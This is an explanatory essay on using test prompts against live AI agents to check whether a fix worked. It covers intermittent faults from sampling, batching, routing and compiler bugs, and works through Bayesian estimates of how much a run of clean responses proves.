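# Test prompts sent to a live AI agent: what clean responses prove about a fix

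## What is a probe of a live agent, and what is it used for?

A probe is a test prompt, with a stated expected behaviour, that someone sends to an AI agent while it is serving real users. Operators probe their own agents to see whether a fault has appeared or a repair has worked. Journalists, researchers and customers probe agents that belong to someone else. Probing costs almost nothing, and it tests the system that users actually use, whereas many other tests run only on a copy.

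Suppose a customer-support agent has quoted the wrong refund rule. An engineer adds a line to its written instructions, asks the live agent the customer's question again, gets the right rule and closes the ticket. The engineer has sent one probe and received one clean response, meaning a response that doesn't show the fault under investigation. This would be nearly enough to show that the fix worked if the agent always gave the same answer to the same question, but agents often don't, so the next customer may still get the wrong rule.

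One such dispute reached British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's support chatbot about bereavement fares. He read in its reply that a customer who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's web page ruled out claims after travel. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The Tribunal later ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. The decision does not record whether Air Canada made the update or whether anyone tested the chatbot afterward.

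### What sits behind the chat window

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that combine a general-purpose model with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks. The software around the model, called a harness, takes in the user's message, runs the tools the model calls and returns the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. A test of the refund agent therefore covers the model, its written instructions, a tool that looks up the policy, perhaps another that issues the refund, a record of the conversation so far, and the servers and traffic-routing software that connect the agent to the customer.

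Any of these parts can differ between the test bench and the live service, or change after the test, so an engineer who tests a copy of the refund agent has not quite tested the one that answers customers. Part of the instructions may lie outside the engineer's control. On the platform of the vendor Yellow.ai, described in *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026), engineers write the business rules for each agent and the platform adds its own general instructions. The model usually belongs to another company. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models from outside developers, and some kept an old model running beside a new one because the upgrade would have broken their agent. A service can also go wrong without anyone touching it, because the systems it depends on may change or fail, as Google's *Monitoring* warns.

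### Where the method comes from

Software engineers were sending test requests to live systems well before anyone built agents from language models. *Synthetic Monitoring* (2017), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, defines the practice as regularly running some of an application's automated tests against the production system (the one that serves real users), with alerts when a test fails. Ryan Murray had coined an earlier name, semantic monitoring, which appeared on the consultancy Thoughtworks' Technology Radar in late 2012.

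The entry's example comes from an online marketplace for cars with close to a hundred services in production. Its engineers redeployed each service several times a day, so nobody could assemble before release the exact combination of versions that would later run together. Instead, every five minutes a script simulated a customer's visit to the live site. It logged in, emptied the list of favourites, ran a search, starred two cars and returned to the homepage, where the favourites counter had to show two. A parameter in the web address marked the visit as a test and kept it out of the company's statistics. The test is a good one largely because a working site shows two every time, so any other number is wrong.

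Google's reliability engineers spelled out why a test that has already passed deserves a second run in production. Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter of their book on running large services, sorts test requests into three sets:

- known bad requests, which ought to produce an error;
- known good requests that engineers can replay against the live system;
- known good requests that they cannot replay there, such as a purchase that would charge a real card.

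All three sets can serve as tests before release, and most of the requests can be reused afterwards as what the chapter calls production probes. Repeating requests that have already passed is useful because the probes exercise a combination of parts that no earlier test covered. The release test probably connected the real server to a fake version of its storage, while the live service has a traffic balancer in front and a real data store behind it, each changing on its own schedule. If a probe fails, the test and live environments differ, and unless the engineers already know why, Google concludes that the site is likely broken.

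That reasoning also applies to agents, if anything more strongly, because an agent has more parts and outside companies control some of them. Google's assumption that such probes "should never fail" does not carry over, because a working web server returns the right page each time, whereas an agent can have an intermittent fault. Such a fault appears on some requests but not on others that look the same, for reasons ranging from random sampling in the model to differences between servers. The useful measure is then the failure rate, *p*, which is the share of comparable requests on which the fault appears. An agent with a *p* of 10% still has the fault but passes nine probes in ten on average.

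Google's engineers had the same problem with tests that inject random failures into a system. They warn that rerunning such a test after a code change does not definitively prove that the fault is gone. They recommend replaying the failing test a few times before starting the repair, because the share of replays that pass indicates how hard it will be to show later that the repair worked. Our engineer with the refund rule skipped that step, and so doesn't know whether the unrepaired agent would also have given the right answer.

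### Probes beside the other ways of checking

Operators have at least three other ways to check whether an agent works. They can evaluate a test copy before release, release a change to a small share of users and compare the results (canarying), or grade the agent's responses to a sample of real users' requests (real-traffic sampling). These methods differ from probes mainly in who writes the input and whether anyone knows the right answer beforehand.

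| Method | Who writes the input | Right answer known beforehand? | Which system answers | Faults it can show | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | Testers | Yes | A test copy, often with stand-in tools | Missing or contradictory instructions, skipped steps | Faults that exist only in the live service |
| Staged release | Users | No | The new version, for a few users | Crashes, delays and errors above the old version's level | Fluent wrong answers |
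| Real-traffic sampling | Users | No, a grader must work it out | The live service | Faults that nobody foresaw | Rare faults, and faults the grader cannot recognise |
| Probe | Testers | Yes | The live service | Faults in the deployed whole, on questions that testers chose | Faults on questions that nobody thought to ask |

Evaluating an agent before release gives engineers more control over the test but makes it less realistic. Chaitanya and Gundakaram's system, PRISM, replays scripted conversations in a simulator and answers every tool call with a prepared result. Engineers can therefore test rare cases, such as a cancelled subscription or a failed lookup, without touching the live bot. But Chaitanya and Gundakaram say that the simulator tests the logic of the instructions, not the tools. Every simulated conversation can still pass if the live refund-lookup tool returns last year's policy.

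Staged release tests a new version on real users' requests, but the usual measures can miss a wrong answer. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests and goes to 5% of users. The overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to overlook, so engineers have to measure the two versions separately and compare them. For that kind of web service, Google favours error codes and response times. Neither would reveal that an agent had given a customer the wrong refund rule, because the agent would respond promptly and with a success code. Staged release can catch such a fault only if somebody also grades the answers.

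Sampling real traffic consists entirely of grading the agent's replies, which is difficult because there is no answer key. Suppose a customer writes that she flew last week and that her mother had died, and asks whether she can still get the cheaper fare. To decide whether the agent replied correctly, the grader (a rule, a model or a person) must know the policy, the date of the flight and what the agent could see of the booking. Anthropic lists this lack of ground truth as a drawback of monitoring live systems, and adds that problems reach users before the operator hears of them. The benefit is that the operator sees questions no tester would have invented.

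A probe tests the live system with a question whose correct answer the tester already knows, so it appeals to an engineer in a hurry. Its weakness is that it covers a narrow range of inputs. A tester's question is usually short, well spelled and first in its conversation. Ten probes about refunds provide very little evidence about how the agent handles exchanges. They may not even provide much evidence about how it handles refunds when the customer brings up the subject after six messages about luggage.

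### Checking a fix and keeping watch

People use probes for two jobs that call for different standards. A one-off check, like the refund engineer's, tests whether a known fault is gone after someone has changed something. In a standing watch, like the car marketplace's, a script sends the same probes every few minutes or every day to catch faults that nobody yet suspects.

If a fault shows on a tenth of requests, a standing watch may miss it at noon but catch it by one o'clock, because it keeps sending probes. All those probes also produce false alerts. A probe every five minutes makes 288 a day, so if the grader wrongly fails one clean response in a thousand, somebody gets an alert about a healthy agent roughly twice a week. A one-off check produces few false alerts, but the engineer uses it to decide whether to close the ticket. If the engineer closes it by mistake, nobody is checking any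 more, and the error lasts until a customer complains.

The informal version of the one-off check seems to be common. Chaitanya and Gundakaram, who work for Yellow.ai, describe how engineers there have been writing an agent's instructions: an engineer drafts them, tries them by hand in the live chat widget and keeps revising until satisfied. This routine is biased when a fault is intermittent, because an engineer who keeps editing and retrying will eventually see a right answer and stop, even if none of the edits did anything. Their remedy is to rerun the full set of tests every day. This is a kind of standing watch, but it runs in the simulator, so their headline figure of 99% "production reliability" over three weeks counts simulated test runs without failures, not conversations with the live agents.

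Surveys suggest that other companies are not much more systematic than the refund engineer. Pan and colleagues, who gathered their data between April and November 2025, found that 74% of deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation and that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products, of which 63% reported low confidence that updates to their models improved the product, and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task. Both samples are small, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leans towards their own professional networks.

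Outsiders check fixes too. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup tested a chatbot that New York City ran for business owners and got advice that would have led owners to break the law. One of its reporters asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers and was correctly told that they did. According to The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), ten colleagues then asked the same question and all got the wrong answer, so the first probe alone would have missed the error.

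Within days of the mayor's promise to repair New York City's chatbot, reporters from The Markup were probing it again. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes how they took a question that a tenants' lawyer had asked the bot and sent it twice in identical words. Both answers differed sharply from the one the lawyer had received, and the reporters suspected that the city was altering the bot while they tested it. When the business magazine Entrepreneur ran its own test, some of the answers that The Markup had reported were now correct, but the bot still gave the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour when it was $16. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had improved some answers and had apparently also narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. The city had taken the bot offline by 4 February 2026. People testing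 the bot through the chat window could not tell whether a correct answer came from a repair or from luck, and the absence of a wrong answer could simply mean that the bot had declined the question.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone reading the result of a probe can mistake a working agent for a broken one or a broken agent for a working one, and people use "false positive" for both mistakes. In Google's chapter on staged releases, a false positive is a good release that the test flags as bad, because "positive" there means that the test found a problem, as it does in medicine. But an engineer checking a repair naturally thinks of "the fix worked" as the positive result, so for that engineer a false positive is a broken agent that passed. Two people who agree that a validation needs fewer false positives may therefore want to reduce opposite errors.

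Plainer names avoid this. A false all-clear is a verdict that a fix worked when the fault remains. A false alarm is a verdict that the agent is faulty when it is working as intended.

For an intermittent fault, "persists" has to be defined by a failure rate. Suppose the refund agent misquoted the rule to 40% of customers before the repair and misquotes it to 2% afterwards. The baseline rate is the failure rate measured with the same probes before the fix, here 40%. The fault is still there, and whether the repair succeeded depends on the tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate the operator would accept after the fix. The operator has to choose this rate before testing, because after a run of clean responses almost any rate will seem to have been the target. If the tolerable rate is 1%, an agent that still fails 2% of the time has not passed, and declaring it repaired is a false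 all-clear.

Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Google's engineers observe that an overly strict definition of acceptable behaviour rejects good releases, while one that is too loose lets bad ones through. After a false all-clear, customers keep receiving the wrong rule, and the company may have to honour it or pay for it, as Air Canada did. A false alarm can waste an engineer's afternoon or lead the company to withdraw a repair that worked. Operators who get too many false alarms also start to ignore the alerts or switch the checks off, and then real faults go unnoticed.

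## Why does a live agent fail on some requests and not on others?

Two customers can ask the same agent the same refund question in the same words, and only one of them gets the wrong rule. Agents are routinely inconsistent in this way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a strong agent that operates a computer's desktop and tried each task in a benchmark ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so its results varied on roughly four tasks in ten. On those tasks, the agent lacked what *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls outcome consistency, which means succeeding or failing the same way on repeated attempts at one task.

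What a second probe adds depends on why the agent fails only sometimes. If each request fails at random, independently of the others, repeating the probe will eventually expose the fault. But if the fault is on one server, or appears only late in a conversation, an engineer can repeat the probe many times without ever triggering it.

### A random draw for every word

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *sᵢ*, its probability is exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*sⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities.

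*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy refund agent with four options for its next move: look up the order, escalate the case, ask the customer to clarify, or deny the request. With respective scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The agent normally looks up the order first, but it refuses about one customer in fifty, and nothing about that customer's request explains the refusal. Halving the temperature cuts refusals to about 0.1%.

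At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the toy agent would always look up the order. But if the wrong option had scored highest, every customer would get it. Lowering the temperature therefore pushes the rate of a fault towards 0% or 100%, depending on which option scores highest.

A single sampled token can have large effects because the model computes every later token from text that includes it. The harness then turns the finished text into an action, and the result feeds into the next round. If the model samples "escalate", it may never receive the order record that would have settled the customer's question.

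In a live agent, it is hard to tell how much variation comes from the model and how much from its tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, separated them by building ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, ten times per task at a temperature of 1. Yagubyan compared every pair of runs of the same task. The sequences of tools had a mean similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, but the similarity was only 0.69 for the details that the agents passed to those tools, such as search terms, dates and message text. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

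Most of that variation did no harm. Failure was linked to differences in which tools the agent chose and in what order, but not to differences in the details it passed to them. Where an agent kept to nearly the same sequence of tools, 90.2% of runs were correct, against 61.2% where it didn't. Yagubyan judged correctness by pattern-matching rules, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so I would treat the figures as a rough guide to today's agents.

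If the refund agent replies without looking up the policy, that may well be a sign of trouble, but a change in wording alone is not. The agents were also less consistent on deliberately vague tasks, so a tester's clear question will tend to get steadier behaviour than a customer's rambling one.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the same prompt often still returns different answers because of how computers round numbers and because a server handles many requests at once.

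Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

An agent can answer the same prompt differently because of batching, according to Thinking Machines Lab. A server groups several users' requests and processes them together, and the software splits up its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. The graphics chip (GPU) then adds the numbers in a different order, which shifts the probabilities slightly. This usually has no effect on the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is more likely, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. The change looks random to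 users because they can't see how busy the server is. Engineers often blame the GPU's many parallel cores, which may finish their share of the work in an unpredictable order. The lab disputes this explanation because a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and return exactly the same result.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct answers, so most of the splits came later. The lab then replaced the operations whose results depended on batch size with versions that always add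 numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

The developers of the serving software SGLang used that repair to build a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials in which one prompt, sent in batches of varying size, produced three or four different outputs in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode slowed the software by about 34% on average, which gives a company with many users a reason to leave it off. The developers recommend it mainly for debugging.

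Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, but rounding can also affect accuracy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, when they ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a short set of competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. On a larger set of problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

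In one of their examples, two tokens were close in probability, and the more likely one changed between runs. In one run "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Models that write long chains of reasoning varied most, since small early differences can grow as the text gets longer. A refund agent that answers in two sentences probably varies less, unless the right and wrong rules are already almost equally likely.

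### Servers that should behave alike

A large service runs on many machines, often of several types, and routing software decides which machine answers each request. If some machines are faulty, the agent fails on the requests sent to them.

OpenAI looked for such differences in autumn 2025, after users complained that its coding agent Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them from service. The team also found a bug in the code that constrains which tokens the model may choose. The bug could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence, and the team believes it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team did not find a single large fault that explained the complaints.

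Anthropic had a more serious episode a few weeks earlier, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach them through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In early August 2025, users began to report poor answers, but Anthropic could not easily tell these reports from the usual complaints. By late August there were enough reports that Anthropic investigated, and it found three separate bugs that overlapped in time.

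From 5 August, a routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, so a tester using Vertex AI could have sent test prompts for weeks without triggering the bug.

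The harm was also uneven between users because routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. One user could get poor answers all morning while a colleague noticed no problem. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That is far above 0.8%, presumably because each person sent many messages and the share of misrouted requests rose steeply at the end of August.

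These percentages measure how many requests reached the wrong servers, not the failure rate *p*, because some of those requests probably still got acceptable answers. Reaching a wrong server was the trigger condition, the state of the system or session required for a fault to appear. Anthropic did not publish how often the answers were bad. It deployed a fix on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

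**Output corruption.** On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own service. A feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong in the text, so English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change.

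The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted at the time that, according to the company, the trouble with the Opus models lasted 56.5 hours. The notice he quoted warned of malformed responses and problems with tool calls in Claude Code, so bad tokens could apparently disrupt the agent's actions as well as its prose.

**Compiler bug.** In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always choose that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in number formats. Claude computes token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token then disagreed, and the token could drop out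 of consideration.

In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers believed they had solved the root cause, so they removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug it had been hiding. The software used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. This shortcut may misjudge the least likely candidates but should never lose the most likely one. A compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

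The bug was hard to pin down because its behavior changed with unrelated operations that ran before or after it, and with whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Code that reproduced the bug on a TPU gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September, then did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported problems consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution. It also switched to an exact search for the top tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

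The engineers had been right about the mismatch in number formats. A test for that mismatch alone could have correctly passed while the service as a whole got worse. An engineer who replayed a customer's failed request with debugging tools on might have got a clean response because the tools were on.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the bugs

Anthropic ordinarily ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that writes a broken line of code and then fixes it still passes a test that grades only the finished program. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, in which a small decline is hard to tell from chance.

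The postmortem doesn't separately explain the spot checks, but at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, there was about a 92% chance that ten unrelated requests would all avoid the wrong servers. Even a request that did reach one might have produced a response that looked fine.

User reports were the best evidence available, but they contradicted one another because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine.

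Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the production systems, where a routing error can show up. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) and by the plan to rely even more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, which affected a search for the largest numbers in a list. That search has a known right answer, so a unit test could check it without the noise of grading prose, though the test would have had to run on a TPU at one of the affected batch sizes. It would not have caught the routing error, which could send requests to the wrong place even when the model's arithmetic was correct.

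### Long conversations and stored memory

A model's answer depends on everything in its context window, which may include instructions, earlier messages, stored notes about the customer and retrieved documents. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when any of this changes, a repeated question is no longer the same request. So a probe in a new chat is a poor test of how the agent will answer that question late in a conversation.

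Long sessions also run software that short ones never use. When a Codex conversation has nearly filled the context window, the harness has the model summarise it, clears the window and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Tibo reports that evaluations confirmed that performance dropped as the number of compactions in a session rose. The share of sessions using compaction had also grown over time, so users could see more failures even if the model hadn't changed. OpenAI improved how Codex handles repeated summaries and advised users to keep conversations short.

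When the refund agent summarizes a long conversation, the summary might include the customer's request but omit the date of her flight. Compaction would then be the fault's trigger condition, so no probe sent in a fresh chat could reach it. The failure rate might be 2% across all customers but zero in short conversations.

### Tools and documents that change

An agent can make the same tool call twice and get different results because a database has changed, a web page has moved, or a service has taken too long to reply. After a timeout, the harness may retry the call or let the model continue without the result. Our refund agent might quote the right rule when its policy search works and guess when the search times out. If timeouts happen mainly when the company is busy, a test prompt sent at a quiet hour, such as seven in the morning, will probably miss the failure.

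A stale document causes a different pattern of failures. If the search tool holds both last year's policy and this year's, small differences in the search terms can determine which one the model reads. Yagubyan's runs suggest this could easily happen, because the details that agents passed to tools varied so much. That variation was harmless with simulated tools, but might not be with a search index that contains two contradictory policies.

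The model can also change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version behind the same model name without announcing it. Fixing the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws) does not prevent any of this. Hydari and Iqbal observe that a seed cannot stop a web page from changing or a service from timing out.

### What an immediate resend can reveal

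Resending a prompt after a surprising answer gives the model a new random draw, but it may leave nearly everything else unchanged. The request may well reach the same server. According to OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching, the company reuses earlier calculations for prompts that begin with the same text, so it routes requests partly by their first tokens. Routing also depends on how busy the machines are, and when traffic exceeds 15 requests a minute, some requests can go to other machines.

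All requests to our refund agent begin with the same instructions, so a few probes on a quiet evening may keep going to the same machine, even if the tester rewords the question. On a busy afternoon, customer traffic may spread the probes across more machines. In the table, a resend is the same prompt sent seconds later in a new chat.

| Source of intermittency | What varies | Would resending the same prompt at once reveal it? |
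|---|---|---|
| Random choice of the next token | Wording, tool calls and sometimes the answer itself | Yes, if the fault is common; a rare one may need many resends |
| Batch size | Tiny shifts in probabilities, which can decide near-ties | Sometimes, but the server may be about as busy as before |
| Compiler bug tied to batch size | Whether the likeliest token is available at all | Unpredictably, and debugging tools may hide it |
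| Hardware type or server pool | Which machine answers, and how engineers configured it | Often not, because the resend may reach the same machine |
| Session length and memory | The text that the model reads before it answers | No, because a new chat lacks the earlier conversation |
| Tool failures and timeouts | Whether the agent gets the information it needs | Only if the tool fails or recovers within those seconds |
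| Conflicting or changing documents | Which policy the agent reads | Sometimes, if the search terms vary; not if the document changes later |
| Unannounced model update | Which version of the model answers | Rarely; this takes a comparison with answers from before the update |

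## What does a single clean response prove?

Suppose the line the engineer added to the refund agent's instructions did nothing, and the agent still misquotes the rule to one customer in five. The engineer still had an 80% chance of seeing the right answer. A single wrong answer would have been much more informative, because it would have shown that the agent could still mislead customers.

No number of clean responses can prove that a fix has completely eliminated a fault, but one confirmed failure after the fix proves that it hasn't. Google makes the same point about software tests in general, saying that passing them doesn't necessarily prove a system is reliable, but failing them generally proves it isn't.

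*AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing agents statistically, warns that a single failure may be noise, just as a single success may be luck. This is fair if the operator only wants to know whether the failure rate is tolerable, since an agent that fails 1% of the time will sometimes fail its first test. But a single failure is still enough to disprove the claim that the fault is gone.

A failed test counts against the fix only if the failure is real. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), developers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a genuine defect, random sampling, or a condition in the environment. If the fault is intermittent, a failure that appears only in some random samples still counts, because customers get some of those samples too. But if the tester's account held the wrong booking, or the grader misread a correct answer, the failure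 isn't evidence about the fix.

### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule gives the confidence an engineer should have after seeing the evidence. Suppose she is 70% confident in the fix before testing. Assume also that a repaired agent never fails, that an unrepaired one fails at rate *p*, and that the probes are independent trials, meaning their outcomes don't share a cause such as one server or one session. After *n* clean responses, her confidence should be:

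0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

Suppose the engineer makes 100 such repairs, of which 70 work and 30 don't, and sends one probe after each. All 70 repaired agents respond cleanly. If *p* is 20%, so do 24 of the 30 broken ones. Repaired agents therefore account for 70 of the 94 clean responses, or 74.5%, so one clean response raises her confidence from 70% to 74.5%.

A single clean response is weaker evidence of a fix when the fault is rarer. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If every affected request had failed, an average of 29.76 of the 30 broken agents would pass one probe, and her confidence would rise only from 70% to 70/99.76, or 70.2%.

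Ten clean responses are much better evidence when *p* is 20%. A broken agent passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so about 3.2 of the 30 broken agents pass. The share of passing agents that are fixed is then 70/73.2, or 95.6%. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

| Failure rate if the fix did nothing | Confidence after one clean response | Confidence after ten |
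|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| 5% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 82.4% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 97.9% | over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that a repaired agent never fails, so in every row one failure would cut her confidence to zero. Without that assumption, a failure still lowers her confidence more than a clean response raises it, but the difference is smaller. If a repaired agent fails 1% of the time and an unrepaired one fails 20% of the time, one failure cuts her confidence from 70% to about 10%, while one clean response raises it to about 74%.

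The result also depends on the starting estimate. A colleague who gives the fix only a 30% chance of having worked should raise that to 35% after one clean response and 80% after ten, again with *p* at 20%. The two engineers can reasonably disagree about closing the ticket after seeing the same ten responses.

The table probably overstates what clean responses prove, for two reasons. First, ten probes that all reach the same healthy server are closer to one trial than to ten. Second, a fix can work only partly. If the new instructions cut the failure rate from 20% to 2%, the agent will pass all ten probes 82% of the time, even though one customer in fifty still gets the wrong rule.

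### Why quick checks often seem to work

Many engineers check a repair once, close the ticket and are usually right, but in the example an engineer would be right on 70 of the 100 tickets without testing anything. If she sends one probe per repair, she catches six of the 30 that failed. She learns about the other 24 only if customers complain, so her record may look better to her than it is.

A better defence of the quick check is that many faults recur consistently, at least under the right conditions. If the refund agent's instructions contain last year's rule, it may give the wrong rule nearly every time anyone asks. Suppose the engineer sent the question 20 times before the repair and got 19 wrong answers. If she recreates the same conditions after the repair, one right answer raises her confidence in it from 70% to about 98%. The conditions include everything the fault depends on, such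 as the type of booking, the state of the tools and the point in the conversation. If the 19 wrong answers came after long conversations, a right answer in a new chat would be poor evidence.

Agents are more likely to behave this consistently on short, simple tasks. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the touchscreen systems in cars. The agent ran six scenarios five times each. Three gave the same outcome every time, including one in which the agent found a known defect. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps were stable, while those with more than seven varied, mostly because some runs broke down before the agent reached a verdict. But five runs can't rule out a fairly common fault. An agent that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of completing five runs without a failure.

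Engineers can also recreate the conditions of a failure by recording it and playing it back. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the inputs and outputs each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. An engineer can then replay the recorded steps up to the fault and run the repaired code from there. In one of the paper's six incidents, a request to sell about $1,000 of stock led a trading tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. On replay, the tool receives the same mistaken order every time. The old version always sells the shares, while the repaired version blocks the sale because it limits the size of an order. Because *p* is 100% before the fix, a single clean replay is enough to show that the fix works for that order.

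A single clean response proves little about other orders. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to check whether their tests would detect them, and the tests detected 51. No test built from the same recordings could have detected 110 of the others, because each recording covers one input and those changes did not affect how the tool handled it. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through.

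This evidence is preliminary because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used a simulated model. Their method also suits faults in a tool better than faults in the model's behaviour. Our engineer changed the model's instructions, so she would have to run the model live to test them, and the results would again depend on random sampling.

### Why the baseline rate comes first

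Each clean response multiplies the odds that the agent is still broken by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that a broken agent fails the test prompt. The engineer needs a value for *p* to know how much a clean response lowers those odds. Google recommends running replays before a repair, and the share that pass is an estimate of 1 − *p*.

Google also suggests turning every reported bug into a test that should fail until someone fixes the bug. If the engineer sends the customer's question to the unrepaired agent 20 times and gets 20 right answers, she hasn't reproduced the fault. Another 20 right answers after the repair wouldn't show that it worked, because she got the same result before it.

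If she knows a prompt only from one user's report, she doesn't know how often it fails. Suppose 10,000 customers asked about refunds and one complained. If everyone who got the wrong rule complained, the failure rate is 0.01%. If only one in a thousand of them did, it is about 10%. The complaint also came from a particular session, which may have contained a trigger condition that the prompt alone doesn't recreate.

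Even a careful rerun may not recreate the failure. In Google's random-failure tests, engineers can reuse the random seed so that parts of the system shut down in the same order, but the simulated user traffic may arrive at different times, so the software may not repeat the steps that failed before.

Anthropic rolled back the suspect change on Sonnet 4 without having reproduced the compiler bug there, so clean responses from Sonnet 4 afterward couldn't show that the rollback had fixed anything.

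The engineer has to measure the baseline failure rate before she deploys the repair, unless somebody keeps a copy of the broken version to test later. The result is an estimate, since two failures in ten probes are compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

### Fixes made when complaints peak

A measured baseline can still mislead if it comes from an unusually bad day. Suppose the refund agent's failure rate stays at 20%, and a script sends it ten probes every morning. The agent fails two on average, but on about 3% of mornings it fails five or more. Over a month, the chance of at least one such morning is about 63%.

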